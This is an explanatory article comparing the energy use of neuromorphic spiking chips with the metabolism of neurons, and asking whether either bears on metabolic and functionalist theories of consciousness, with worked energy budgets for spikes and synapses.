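# Energy efficiency in neuromorphic chips and metabolic dependence in organisms

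## Spiking chips, living cells and the question about consciousness

A neuromorphic chip is a computer chip whose circuits are organised like networks of neurons, the signalling cells of the brain. These chips usually hold their memory beside the processing circuits. The circuits communicate by spikes, brief all-or-nothing signals that are electrochemical in neurons and voltage pulses or small data packets in chips. Engineers value neuromorphic chips mainly because they can do certain kinds of computing on little power, and often cite the human brain as the example to follow.

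A separate body of work in philosophy and neuroscience ties consciousness to metabolism, the chemical activity by which an organism takes in matter and energy and uses them to build, repair and run itself. Since both literatures deal with energy, someone might connect them by arguing that if brains are conscious partly because of how they use energy, and neuromorphic chips use energy more like brains do, then perhaps those chips are closer to consciousness than ordinary computers are. Judging that argument requires looking at what energy does in a cell and in a circuit.

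### Power and energy

Physicists measure energy in joules. Power is the rate at which something uses energy, and its unit, the watt, is one joule per second. A processor that draws less power can still use more energy if it takes longer to do the same job. For example, a processor that draws 100 watts and finishes in one second uses 100 joules, while one that draws 10 watts but takes twenty seconds uses 200.

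*Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) estimates that the human brain uses roughly 25 watts and has about a hundred billion neurons and at least a hundred trillion synapses, the junctions where neurons signal to one another. If the neurons shared that power equally, each would use 250 trillionths of a watt. Other estimates of the brain's power are closer to 20 watts, or about 1.7 million joules a day, which is a little over 400 kilocalories of food.

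Comparisons with computers usually start from these figures. An Nvidia H100, a processor for large AI models, draws hundreds of watts, but *More than MACs* (2025) objects that comparing this with the brain's 20 watts ignores how much work each system does in a given time. Accounting for that work can favor either system. *Bottom-up and top-down approaches for the design of neuromorphic processing systems* (2021) notes that even the most efficient version of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, needed about a hundred times the brain's power and could only play Go.

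### What a spike costs a neuron

A neuron's thin membrane separates the salty fluid inside the cell from the salty fluid outside, which has far more sodium and far less potassium. These differences in concentration, called ion gradients, store energy because ions will flow from the more concentrated side to the less concentrated side as soon as something lets them through. At rest, the voltage inside the cell is about 70 millivolts lower than outside.

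Signals from other neurons raise that voltage. Once it passes a threshold, sodium channels in the membrane open, sodium rushes in, and the voltage swings positive. The sodium channels then close, potassium flows out through its own channels, and the voltage falls back. This rise and fall is called a spike, and in most neurons it is over within a few thousandths of a second. The ions all move down their electrochemical gradients, so the spike itself draws on energy that the cell stored beforehand.

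A neuron restores its ion gradients using ATP, the molecule that carries usable energy to most processes in a cell, which it makes mostly from glucose and oxygen. *Energy expenditure computation of a single bursting neuron* describes how a protein in the membrane, the sodium–potassium pump, splits one ATP molecule to push three sodium ions out and bring two potassium ions in. Physiologists often draw this system as an electrical circuit, after the model that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley built for the giant nerve fibre of the squid. *Metabolic efficiency with fast spiking in the squid axon* describes the membrane as a capacitor (a component that stores charge), the channels as variable conductors, and the ion gradients as batteries. In a living cell the pump has to keep recharging these batteries, which the circuit diagram does not show. *The Energy Coding of a Structural Neural Network*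 accordingly treats the power of the model's batteries as nearly equal to the power that the pump consumes.

*Neural Energy Supply-Consumption Properties Based on Hodgkin-Huxley Model* calculates the energy used by one model spike by counting ions. The spike lets in 1.429 millionths of a coulomb of charge through each square centimetre of membrane, or about 8.9 trillion sodium ions. The sodium pump removes three ions per ATP molecule, so it needs about 3 trillion molecules to remove them all. At 50,000 joules per mole of ATP, this takes a quarter of a millionth of a joule per square centimetre. A real neuron has only a small fraction of a square centimetre of membrane, so its spikes use correspondingly less energy.

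The squid model probably also overstates the energy that a spike takes in other neurons. According to *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand*, older theoretical budgets assigned nearly half of a neuron's energy to recovering from spikes, but measured sodium entry during a spike was only 25 per cent above the theoretical minimum. *The Energy Homeostasis Principle* cites a budget for neurons firing four times a second in which only 22 per cent of the energy goes on restoring sodium after spikes, 20 per cent on holding the resting voltage, and about half on the currents that incoming signals set off at synapses.

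A neuron uses extra energy when it fires. In the model neuron of *Consequences of Converting Graded to Action Potentials upon Neural Information Coding*, energy use rises with the firing rate, up to 390 million ATP molecules a second. But a silent neuron also uses a lot of energy, because its gradients leak and the pump must keep working against the leak. Signalling of all kinds takes about three quarters of the energy used by grey matter, the brain tissue that holds most of the cell bodies and synapses. Much of the rest goes on upkeep, such as making proteins and fats and moving them to where the cell needs them. The pump is one of those proteins, and when it wears out, the cell uses ATP to build a replacement.

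### What a neuromorphic chip contains

Carver Mead coined the word "neuromorphic" after observing that a transistor can directly imitate ion channels when operated below the voltage at which it fully switches on. Engineers have since built analogue, digital and mixed neuromorphic chips. According to *Energy Aware Development of Neuromorphic Implantables* (2025), the hardware in all of them physically implements a simplified spiking neuron.

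The simplest widely used one, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, makes a good partner for the living cell. In analogue form it needs little more than a capacitor, a resistor, a voltage detector and a switch. Incoming spikes deliver current I to the capacitor C and raise its voltage V, while the resistor R lets charge leak away:

C × (rate of change of V) = I − V/R

When V reaches a fixed threshold, the detector sends a spike and the switch resets V to its starting value. In a digital chip, V is a number in memory and the spike is a short message containing its sender's address. Both kinds of circuit add up inputs and fire at a threshold, as a neuron does, but neither reproduces the ions or the pump.

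Patel, Tanveer and colleagues (2025), in *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence*, describe how thousands of such units make up a working chip. The design is event-driven, meaning a unit works only when a spike arrives and is nearly idle otherwise. The chip stores the strength of each connection beside the circuits that use it. A conventional computer has to move such numbers between a separate memory and processor, which takes time and energy. Some neuromorphic chips, such as IBM's TrueNorth, run networks trained on other machines, while Intel's Loihi can adjust its connection strengths as it runs. *The brain as a blueprint* (2025) predicts savings from these features that could reach orders of magnitude, helped by sparse activity, in which few units are active at any moment.

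These descriptions seldom include the power supply, though it is where the circuit and the cell differ most. A regulator takes current from a battery or the mains and holds the chip's supply voltage nearly constant. Each time the circuit fires and resets, it uses some charge, which the supply line replaces. The supply line powers the circuit's spikes as ion gradients power the neuron's. But the neuron maintains its own gradients, using pumps it built and ATP it made. It needs glucose and oxygen from outside, just as the chip needs current, but nothing in the circuit makes or repairs the regulator, the capacitor or the wires.

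### Consciousness and two views of it

A system is conscious, in the sense used here, if there is something it is like to be that system. There is probably something it is like to be a bat, for example, but probably nothing it is like to be a stone. The phrase "something it is like" comes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, and the neuroscientist Anil Seth (2025) adopts it as a baseline in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*. Seth distinguishes consciousness from intelligence, which concerns what a system can do.

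Functionalism is the view that a system's mental states are determined by what its states do, whatever it is made of. In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) illustrate this view by comparing the mind to a heart, which is a heart because it pumps blood, whether it is made of muscle or titanium.

A metabolic view holds that consciousness depends on metabolism, or on the self-maintenance that metabolism makes possible. Bishop and Nasuto (2026) take such a view in *From Maps to Metabolism*. They trace consciousness to "metabolically grounded physical dynamics" and deny that abstract computation could produce it, though they allow that an artificial system might be conscious.

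The two views partly overlap. Chandaria and colleagues class several theories that tie consciousness to self-maintenance as functionalist in a broad sense, because some other material might in principle maintain itself in the relevant way. These theories conflict more sharply with computational functionalism, the narrower claim that the functions that matter are computations. Its defenders can reply that metabolism and self-maintenance were part of how consciousness happened to evolve, and that a system with the right information processing could be conscious without either.

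*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) points out that someone can accept that the mind is computation and still deny that digital machines could be conscious, if the computation has to be analogue or a hybrid of analogue and digital. A computational functionalist might therefore think that an analogue neuromorphic chip could be conscious and a digital one could not, regardless of how much electricity either used.

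### From low power to brain-likeness

One tempting argument has two premises: brains are conscious and run under tight energy limits, and neuromorphic chips run on little power. Its conclusion is that the chips share with brains the energetic feature that matters for consciousness.

Few sources make this argument so directly, but several make parts of it. An article on biological computation from Research in Estonia (2026) calls the brain an energy-limited organ and says this limit shapes what it can represent and how it learns. Garrick Orchard of Intel told Communications of the ACM that the neuromorphic field hopes to emulate the "incredible energy efficiency" of biology. *A Non-equilibrium Thermodynamic Framework of Consciousness* (2020) comes closest to connecting the two ideas. It places neuromorphic hardware in a "grey area" between conventional chips and brains, and suggests that research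 on energy-efficient AI hardware could revive research on machine consciousness. Its favoured candidate is a self-organising network of silver nanowires, but energy efficiency is only part of the network's appeal, along with memory and self-organisation.

Other writers who discuss neuromorphic chips or brain-like efficiency in connection with consciousness do not use low power as evidence of it. *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (2025) treats brain-like efficiency as a practical gain that would make artificial conscious agents cheaper and more widely available if anyone built them. Benitez, Pennartz and Senn, in *The conductor model of consciousness, our neuromorphic twins, and the human-AI deal*, argue from neuromorphic engineering that artificial consciousness is possible, but their argument depends on artificial neurons working as biological ones do. Seth thinks it plausible that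 the more analogue or neuromorphic hardware becomes, the harder it is to move its functions to a different material. He lists energy efficiency as a benefit of spiking chips but draws no conclusion about consciousness from it.

The argument's first premise is about a limit on energy, but its second is only about how much energy a chip uses. Low power use doesn't show that energy constrains the chip. A wristwatch draws a few millionths of a watt and has all the energy it needs until its battery runs down, while a data centre that has reached the cap on its grid connection is tightly constrained even though it draws a hundred million watts.

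Giving the chip a tight energy budget would close that gap, but the argument has a larger one, because it also assumes that the energy limit is the feature that matters for consciousness. Metabolic views disagree about which feature matters. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, complains that it is often unclear which property of animals computers are supposed to lack, or why it should matter. Some wording in the literature makes this problem easy to miss. Chandaria and colleagues report a proposal by Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru that consciousness may require computation that is, among other things, "energetically grounded". A reader who had just seen a chip's power figures could easily think that the chip meets this condition.

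### Four energetic properties

At least four different properties could be the "energetic feature" in the argument.

**Low energy use** means using few joules for a given task or operation. An LED bulb, for example, gives as much light as an old filament bulb for a fraction of the electricity. Makers of neuromorphic chips advertise this property, and it is the only one of the four that a figure in joules per operation can establish.

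**Energy feedback** occurs when a system's own energy reserves affect what its signalling parts do next. A phone that slows its processor when the battery runs low is a simple example. The neuron has this feedback built in, since without ATP its ion gradients run down and it can no longer fire. The integrate-and-fire circuit lacks it as long as the voltage regulator works, because the regulator keeps changes in the supply from reaching the circuit.

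**Self-maintenance** is a system's use of energy to produce and repair the parts that capture and use that energy. A houseplant uses sugar to grow leaves, which catch the light it needs to make more sugar. Similarly, a neuron uses ATP to replace worn-out pumps and the enzymes that make ATP. A phone can have sophisticated energy feedback, but it doesn't use energy to make or repair its own battery.

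**Precariousness** is the condition of a system whose parts decay and whose organisation is permanently lost if its activity stops sustaining it. If a baker leaves a sourdough starter unfed for long enough, the yeast dies, and fresh flour will not revive it. A neuron deprived of oxygen and glucose also dies, but much faster. A neuromorphic circuit that loses power only stops, and it can start again from its reset value when the power returns.

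Energy use can be high or low regardless of whether a system has the other properties. A hummingbird burns energy faster for its weight than almost any other vertebrate, yet it repairs itself and can starve like other animals. An engineer could cut the power of the integrate-and-fire circuit a thousandfold without giving it any means of repairing itself or any way to die. On a metabolic view that requires self-maintenance or precariousness, then, low power use is not even weak evidence of consciousness until someone shows that the saving comes from one of those properties.

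## What metabolic views of consciousness ask of a system's energy use

Metabolic views of consciousness began as answers to a question about life. An animal has to keep eating and breathing to survive, whereas a stone can lie unchanged for a million years without doing anything. The philosopher Hans Jonas summed up the animal's situation in a line that Seth quotes: "The organism has to keep going, because to be going is its very existence." An organism lasts only as long as it keeps replacing its matter with new matter from outside. Jonas thought that anything in this position has a stake in what happens to it, and he saw in that stake the beginnings of an inner life. The line Seth quotes sets no limit on how much energy an organism can use to keep going.

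### From self-production to experience

The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela described more exactly what living things keep doing. They called it autopoiesis, from the Greek for "self-production". An autopoietic system is a network of processes that regenerates its own components and maintains a boundary between itself and its surroundings. In a cell, the standard example, proteins help build the membrane that keeps them together. A car factory, as Seth points out, produces cars and not factories, and a computer turns inputs into outputs without producing itself. Maturana and Varela extended this theory of living organisation to cognition, but extending it to conscious experience takes further argument.

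Ezequiel Di Paolo, who works in the "enactive" tradition that Varela helped to found, argued that self-production alone does not explain why anything should matter to an organism. He added adaptivity, the ability to notice a dangerous trend and correct it before it becomes fatal, as a hungry animal does when it looks for food well before it starves. He also added precariousness, which means that an organism's parts break down once the rest of the network stops supporting them. Success or failure at rebuilding them therefore has consequences for the organism itself, which it would not have if the parts lasted forever anyway.

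The philosopher Evan Thompson, in *Mind in Life*, treats mind as an enriched form of the organisation already found in living things. This raises the question of whether all living things feel, as biopsychism holds. Most metabolic views are more modest. Seth, for example, defends biological naturalism, which he defines as the claim that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them.

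In *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism*, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who was influenced by Thompson's book, starts from what metabolism is like at the scale of nanometres. Water molecules hit each large molecule in a cell trillions of times a second, and the cell works by nudging this random motion in useful directions. This allows even a bacterium to steer. *E. coli* compares the chemicals around it now with those of a few seconds ago, then swims straight on if conditions are improving and tumbles at random if they are getting worse. A digital camera also senses and computes, but not to keep itself in existence, so the bacterium has a minimal point of view that the camera lacks. Godfrey-Smith doubts that this is enough for experience, which he thinks needs the richer sensing and acting found in animals.

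Godfrey-Smith holds a fine-grained kind of functionalism. On his view, a robot could really perceive and learn, in the broad sense of those words. In a living brain, however, information processing and metabolism affect each other down to the level of single cells, and these interactions are part of what the system does. A silicon machine that lacks them therefore differs from a brain in its functions as well as its materials. He concludes only that there is no reason to think such a machine could have experience relevantly like ours.

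*The feasibility of artificial consciousness through the lens of neuroscience* (2023), by Jaan Aru, Matthew Larkum and Mac Shine, supplied the phrase "skin in the game", which many writers now use for what machines lack. Seth takes it to mean that living systems constantly maintain themselves at several levels at once. His argument starts from predictive processing, a family of theories in which perception is the brain's best guess about the causes of its sensory signals. Some of these guesses are about the inside of the body and mainly help keep it within safe limits. Seth links whether emotions feel good or bad to this regulation. Because each neuron also has to keep itself intact, he sees a continuous connection from cell maintenance to conscious feeling.

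### Three senses of "metabolism"

"Metabolism" can mean much less than these writers need it to. *Is Metabolism Necessary?* (Boden, 1998) distinguishes three senses, each more demanding than the last. Boden was asking whether computer programs and robots could be alive. Her answer does not settle what is conscious, but the distinctions help with both questions.

In its weakest sense, metabolism means only dependence on energy. The biologist Tom Ray built virtual worlds in which self-copying programs competed for computer memory, and he regarded them as an experiment in creating life. These programs meet this standard because cutting the power destroys them. The spiking activity of a neuromorphic chip also meets it, though the chip itself can survive for years without power.

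A stronger sense requires an individual supply of energy that the system uses for its own behaviour. Around 1950 the neurophysiologist Grey Walter built two small wheeled robots, Elmer and Elsie, which stopped from time to time to recharge their batteries. Boden accepts that robots like these could count as alive in this sense. Simulated animals with "energy levels" could not, because their energy is only a number in a program. A neuromorphic chip would make each charge last longer, but the robot would have an individual supply even with a wasteful processor.

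In the strongest sense of metabolism, the one biologists normally have in mind, an organism uses energy to build and maintain its body as well as to power its behaviour. Boden (1999) calls this the body's "self-production". The organism has to chemically convert outside energy into an internal currency such as ATP, store some of it, release it when needed and deal with the waste. Virtual creatures and familiar robots don't do this. Neither does a cardiac pacemaker, even though it sits inside a living body and keeps the heart beating, because the body's metabolism neither built it nor repairs it. The same would be true of a neuromorphic implant.

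Boden allows metabolism to pause. She would not call a frozen spore dead even if it turned out to have stopped metabolising completely, as long as it could start again. A chip can also stop and restart, but the spore differs from it by going back to building itself once it thaws.

### No view requires low energy cost

Proponents of metabolic views seldom discuss all four energetic properties by name, so some entries below are interpretations. "Implied" marks a property that a view seems to require but that its proponents don't state as a condition.

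| View | Low energy cost | Energy feedback | Self-maintenance | Precariousness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jonas | No | Implied | Yes | Yes |
| Maturana and Varela (on life and cognition) | No | Left open | Yes, by definition | Left open |
| Di Paolo | No | Yes, as one case of adaptivity | Yes | Yes |
| Thompson | No | Yes, following Di Paolo | Yes | Yes |
| Godfrey-Smith | No | Implied | Yes, for experience like ours | Implied |
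| Aru, Larkum and Shine | No | Left open | Yes | Implied |
| Seth | No | Yes, as part of regulating the body | Yes, on the version he favours | Implied |

Every row has the same entry in the first column. Some of these writings do discuss efficiency, but in other roles. Seth, for instance, suggests that evolution might have settled on computation partly because it saves energy. He also takes the brain's efficiency as a hint that its computations, if it has any, cannot be separated from its tissue (the idea of "mortal computation"). In both cases efficiency is a clue to what kind of process the brain runs, not what makes that process conscious.

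A phrase in Seth's account could mislead readers here. He draws on the free energy principle, a theory associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, which holds that living things persist by minimising "free energy". This sounds like a demand for low power, but the quantity is statistical. If s stands for an organism's sensory signals, x for their hidden causes and q for the organism's current guess about those causes, then

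F = −ln p(s) + D[q(x) ‖ p(x | s)]

The term −ln p(s), called surprisal, measures how unexpected the signals are under the organism's model of the world. A signal with a probability of one half has a surprisal of about 0.7, and one with a probability of one in a hundred has about 4.6. D measures how far the guess is from the best possible one and is never negative, so F cannot be lower than the surprisal. Both terms are calculated from probabilities, so F is not measured in joules. An organism can lower F by improving its guess or by acting so that it receives the signals it expects.

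Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information uses at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. Splitting one ATP molecule releases about 28 times as much. Seth also cites work by Biswa Sengupta and colleagues which suggests that a system with accurate predictions will avoid changes of state that use a lot of energy. He argues that the free energy in metabolism and in perception may be, in some physical sense, the same thing, though he acknowledges that this is disputed. Even if the two are equivalent, Landauer's principle sets only a minimum, so a system could make excellent predictions while using a million times that much energy, or use very little and predict nothing.

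### Where neuromorphic chips might qualify

Seth describes five scenarios in which an artificial system might be conscious. In two of them, consciousness is ordinary computation, which either emerges as machines become more intelligent or has to be built in by engineers following a theory. In these two scenarios, a neuromorphic chip would be no better a candidate for consciousness than a conventional computer, since the conventional computer could run the same computation using more energy.

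Neuromorphic hardware is most relevant if consciousness is a kind of computation that only certain physical systems can carry out. Seth allows that the right neuromorphic chip might be one of those systems, but adds that if only living systems can perform the relevant computations, the chip would have to be alive as well. He knows of no existing theory of consciousness that uses this scenario, so it is more an unexplored possibility than a position supported by evidence.

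Seth's remaining scenarios do not explain consciousness as computation. In the weaker one, consciousness depends on properties such as continuous change, electric fields or very precise timing, which some other material might share with brains. An analogue chip could plausibly have a few of these. In the stronger one, to which Seth leans, consciousness depends on living material, or on functions that include their material by definition, as digestion includes real food. Conscious AI would then have to be living AI, though it need not be made of carbon. Seth accepts that a robot with real energy needs could have a non-biological form of homeostasis, the regulation that keeps a variable within the limits a system needs. But he does not think this would make it autopoietic. On the view he favours, a robot that regulates its battery level would still lack what consciousness requires.

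In *Artificial consciousness: a perspective from the free energy principle* (2024), the philosopher Wanja Wiese proposes a test that some neuromorphic chips might pass more easily than conventional computers. As Seth summarises it, the test roughly requires a system's computational dynamics to match its physical dynamics. Suppose a conventional computer simulates two neurons, A and B, with A exciting B. It stores both as numbers in memory, fetches them into a processor, updates them and writes them back. Although A acts directly on B in the simulation, its effect passes through the processor in the hardware. In an analogue neuromorphic chip, current from A's circuit can charge B's capacitor, so the physical causes follow the same path as the simulated ones.

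This is the best case for treating a chip's power figures as evidence about consciousness, because the layout that produces the match also saves energy by cutting out trips to memory. But a chip can save energy without the match. Many digital neuromorphic chips keep memory nearby but use a single circuit to update many neurons in turn, which breaks the match again, and power measurements could not distinguish these chips from ones that preserve it.

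Integrated information theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, also ties consciousness to physical causes. It identifies consciousness with a certain kind of integrated cause-and-effect structure in a physical system. According to Seth, a network whose signals only run forward would have no consciousness on this theory, while one with the right physical feedback loops would have some, whatever it was made of. The theory gives life no special role, so a neuromorphic chip with the right loops could qualify as conscious even if it drew a kilowatt of mains power and never repaired itself.

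Chandaria and colleagues separate these two sorts of requirement. They group theories of consciousness by the level of description that each treats as critical: behaviour, computation, intrinsic causal structure, the organism, or the organism together with its environment. Theories of physical integration belong to the causal level, and theories of self-maintenance to the organismic one. A chip could therefore do well at the causal level and fail completely at the organismic level. The choice of level greatly affects the results of their model. Its illustrative estimates of the probability that current language models are conscious run from below 0.01 to about 0.8, depending on which theories get the most weight and how one reads the evidence. They warn that this range shows how much the assumptions matter and is not an empirical finding. Anyone who assessed a neuromorphic chip in this way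 would also have to choose which levels to give the most weight.

### The argument one premise at a time

The writers above differ in detail, but a general argument from metabolism to consciousness might run like this:

1. In a living brain, what neurons signal depends on what they do to stay alive.
2. Conscious experience depends on that combined activity in detail, and not only on the brain's broad abilities to perceive, remember and decide.
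3. A system that does not maintain itself cannot reproduce the activity in enough detail.
4. Therefore a system that does not maintain itself is not conscious.

There is good evidence that signalling in the brain depends on the processes that keep cells alive. Seth cites a study by Chaitanya Chintaluri and Tim Vogels (2023), according to which some neurons may fire partly to prevent a build-up of damaging oxygen compounds, so a spike can help maintain the cell as well as carry a signal. Godfrey-Smith gives the example of nitric oxide, a small molecule that affects how synapses change. It spreads between neurons, and blood vessels and supporting cells also release it and take it up. He also notes that neurons respond differently to a repeated stimulus because their own activity has changed them. These findings show that signalling and survival processes interact in real brains, but not how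 much of that interaction is needed for experience.

The second premise is much harder to support. Christian de Weerd's report on biological naturalism for the research organisation Rethink Priorities describes one way to do it, which is to show that metabolism explains some feature of experience and that no experience could lack this feature. Seth's account of emotion is a reasonable start on the first part. If feeling good or bad is closely connected with regulating a living body, then a machine with nothing to regulate may be unable to suffer or enjoy anything. But it could still have experiences that are neither pleasant nor unpleasant, such as a bare experience of blue. To address this, Seth tentatively suggests that a formless feeling of being alive might underlie all other experience, and the argument depends heavily on this suggestion.

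Comparing species is unlikely to show whether consciousness depends on metabolism. The philosopher Jonathan Birch has proposed testing biological theories by looking for features that occur together with independent signs of consciousness. If warm-bloodedness were necessary for consciousness, for example, cold-blooded animals should lack the forms of learning that seem to indicate it. As de Weerd explains, this method cannot test metabolism because every animal has a metabolism. Birch thinks biological naturalists would be desperate if they fell back on such a universal property after failing the other tests. That seems too harsh on someone like Godfrey-Smith, who started from metabolism for his own reasons, but his view is equally hard to refute or confirm by this method.

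The premise about self-maintenance depends on how much detail is "enough". Tyler Brunet and Marta Halina argue that molecular machines, including computers that exploit random thermal motion, could have the fine-grained features that interest Godfrey-Smith. If they are right, some of what he values in metabolism might be possible without a living cell, though it would require hardware very different from today's spiking chips.

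### Replacing neurons one at a time

David Chalmers argues against the second premise with a thought experiment in which surgeons replace a person's neurons one by one with silicon devices. Each device gives the same output as the original neuron for every possible input, so the person talks and acts as before, and still says that coffee smells good. If silicon cannot support experience, the person's experience must either disappear suddenly when some particular neuron is replaced, or fade while the person sincerely reports that nothing has changed. Chalmers finds both very hard to believe, and concludes that experience depends on organisation and would survive the operation.

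In another version, a switch passes control of the body back and forth between a person's brain and a silicon backup. If experience depended on the material, it would change each time the switch was flipped, and the person would never notice.

The philosopher Ned Block replies that this begs the question. If experience does depend on material, the operation affects it whatever the patient says, and people can fail to notice a change in their experience. Godfrey-Smith instead objects to the set-up, because whether two systems behave "the same" depends on how closely one looks. A silicon device might match a neuron's average firing but not its exact timing, nor the way it varies from one repetition to the next. As more neurons were replaced, the person's brain would work more and more differently, and the person's behaviour would change too. He thinks the internal differences remove the experience,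 and the differences in behaviour are symptoms of them. The philosopher Rosa Cao gives the example of nitric oxide, which the silicon devices would have to detect at an unmanageable number of points.

One could answer that the operation only has to be imaginable, but Seth objects that we learn little about our world by imagining something that its laws probably rule out. De Weerd concludes that the argument mainly persuades people who already doubted that biology was necessary, which seems right as a summary of the debate.

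The reply works better for some energetic properties than for others, though. Because of energy feedback, a neuron fires differently when its fuel runs short, so a device that did not respond to fuel levels would not be an exact replacement. Godfrey-Smith can fairly say that Chalmers has left this feedback out. But an engineer could in principle fit the device with a sensor for glucose and oxygen and make it respond as the neuron would.

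A neuron takes days or longer to replace many of its proteins, while a spike is over almost at once. For an hour, say, a device with the fuel sensor and very durable parts, but no means of repairing itself, might therefore send exactly the signals that the neuron would have sent. Someone who holds that self-maintenance is necessary for consciousness could not point to a difference in signalling during that hour. They would have to say either that repair matters to experience even while it makes no difference to any signal, or that repair and signalling cannot be separated so neatly. The second answer has some support, since lasting changes at synapses require newly made proteins. But it is a claim about how neurons work, and experiments would have to establish how quickly a neuron's activity changes when repair stops.

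### Why the missing property should matter

Schwitzgebel divides biological naturalists into two groups. Some think that computers, at least of familiar kinds, will never match the broad abilities of conscious animals, because those abilities need something such as a metabolism. Others think that a computer could match them without being conscious, because its small-scale processes would be of the wrong kind.

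Members of the first camp must identify an ability that consciousness requires and show that computers could not realistically have it. Schwitzgebel suggests a frog as the test case, if frogs are conscious. There is no obvious reason an ordinary computer could never control a body as well as a frog does. Most of the leading scientific candidates for what consciousness requires, such as sharing information widely or monitoring one's own states, also seem possible for computers.

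He has two arguments against the second camp. One, developed with Jeremy Pober, is that intelligent creatures have plausibly evolved elsewhere with very different chemistry, and it would be arrogant to assume that only creatures made like us are conscious. This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks carbon is essential, but a much smaller one for metabolic views, because evolved aliens would presumably also have to feed and repair themselves. Neither Godfrey-Smith nor Seth insists on particular molecules.

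Schwitzgebel's other, stronger argument starts from the expectation that consciousness plays some important part in a creature's psychology. If two systems learn, plan, talk and cooperate equally well, but only one is conscious, consciousness seems not to play that part. He does not call this impossible, but he thinks anyone who believes it should argue for it.

He tentatively places Godfrey-Smith in the first camp. *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism* fits the second at least as well, since it grants that a robot could truly perceive and learn while lacking experience like ours. Godfrey-Smith answers the charge that he has cut consciousness off from psychology by saying that the fine details of living systems matter for cognition too. His main example is that brains change constantly as a result of their own activity, whereas engineers design computers not to. This difference is real, but it supports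 the metabolic view only indirectly, since Intel's Loihi chip already adjusts its connections as it runs and doesn't maintain itself.

A better answer for metabolic views may be that self-maintenance gives a system standards of its own. Running out of sugar is bad for a cell whether or not anyone else cares, while a chip's wrong answer is bad for its user. This answer would tie the missing property to pleasure and suffering, which surely have a place in psychology, but it does not explain the bare experience of blue.

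Defenders also have to say what counts as self-maintenance. De Weerd calls this the description problem: for any biological property, someone can write an abstract description that an ordinary digital system would satisfy. Schwitzgebel has argued that conventional AI systems could count as autopoietic, and Ray's programs did copy the code they were made of. Boden's strongest sense of metabolism, in which a system uses real energy to build a real body, would exclude them. But then Schwitzgebel can ask why experience should depend on a real body when an abstract equivalent has the same structure. A follower of Jonas might say that only the real organism can cease to exist by failing. People who believe in virtual life deny this, because their creatures also vanish when the power goes off.

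## How a limited energy supply shaped the brain's code

The general argument from metabolism to consciousness begins with the claim that what neurons signal depends on what they do to stay alive. Evidence that a limited energy supply shaped how neurons signal would support this claim. At any moment, most neurons in the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, seem to be nearly silent, and many neuroscientists think this is because spikes use so much energy. Testing that idea requires estimates of how much energy a spike uses and how much the brain has available.

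### Counting ions

David Attwell and Simon Laughlin published an influential energy budget for rat cortex in 2001. AI Impacts' *Metabolic Estimates of Rate of Cortical Firing* (2015) quotes their figures for a single spike. At least 288 million sodium ions have to enter the neuron to start the spike and send it along the axon, the fibre that leads to other cells. Attwell and Laughlin multiplied this by four, because sodium flowing in and potassium flowing out overlap in time and partly cancel. At three sodium ions per ATP molecule, a spike costs

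4 × 288 million ÷ 3 = 384 million ATP molecules.

The factor of four came from the squid. *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum* (Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell, 2012) replaced it with the mammalian value of 1.24, which reduces the estimated energy use to about 119 million ATP molecules.

The same method works for synapses. *The Cost of Cortical Computation* (Lennie, 2003) gives a charge for one incoming signal that corresponds to about 420,000 sodium ions entering the receiving cell. Removing them takes 140,000 ATP molecules. That is far less than a spike uses, but one spike can set off these currents at thousands of synapses.

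Howarth and colleagues multiplied such costs by an assumed firing rate of four spikes a second and added the energy needed to hold the resting voltage. They assumed that upkeep takes another quarter of the total. This gave 27.2 micromoles of ATP per gram of rat cortex per minute, which is 18 to 46 per cent below the 33 to 50 that measurements of glucose use imply. The most likely reason is that their figure for upkeep is too low, since other studies put it as high as half of all the energy the brain uses.

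Engl, Jolivet and colleagues (2016), in *Non-signalling energy use in the developing rat brain*, measured upkeep more directly and found that it uses a large share of the brain's energy. They blocked one process at a time in slices of young rat brain and recorded how far oxygen use fell. Rebuilding two kinds of protein filament in the cell's internal skeleton accounted for 25 and 22 per cent of oxygen use, and making fats for another 18 per cent. Making proteins used little.

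Estimates of how signalling energy divides between spikes and synapses have also changed. *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design* suggests that early energy budgets underestimated how often synapses release transmitter, the chemical that carries signals between neurons. *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand* adds that recycling the packets of transmitter may use more energy than those budgets allowed. Both corrections raise the synapses' estimated share of the energy. A code with fewer spikes still saves energy on both spikes and synapses, because spikes trigger most synaptic activity.

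*The metabolic costs of cognition* (Jamadar, Behler and colleagues, 2025) gives a total of about 17 watts for the whole human brain, a little below the estimates of 20 to 25 watts mentioned earlier. The brain makes up 2 per cent of the body's weight and accounts for 20 per cent of its energy use at rest. Concentrating on a task adds only about 5 per cent to the brain's consumption. That figure comes from brain scans of glucose use and blood flow, since measuring ATP directly in a living human brain would be highly invasive (Quanta Magazine, *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think*, 2025).

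### How many spikes the supply can support

Lennie worked backward from the measured energy supply to estimate how much firing human cortex could support. Brain scans show that each gram of cortex uses about 0.40 micromoles of glucose a minute. At 30 ATP molecules per glucose molecule, 475 grams of cortex produce 3.4 × 10²¹ ATP molecules a minute. Drugs that stop the sodium pump cut energy use by about half, so the pump uses 1.7 × 10²¹ of these molecules. Keeping neurons and their supporting cells at their resting voltage takes 1.3 × 10²¹ of the pump's share. Calculated before rounding, this leaves 3.9 × 10²⁰ ATP molecules a minute for firing, or 6.5 × 10¹⁸ a second.

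Human neurons have longer fibres and more synapses than rat neurons. Lennie therefore estimated that a human spike, including its effects at synapses, costs 2.4 billion ATP molecules, of which the pump uses 2.2 billion. With 19 billion neurons in the cortex, the average firing rate that the supply can support is

available ATP per second ÷ (ATP per spike × number of neurons)

= 6.5 × 10¹⁸ ÷ (2.2 × 10⁹ × 1.9 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 0.16 spikes per second.

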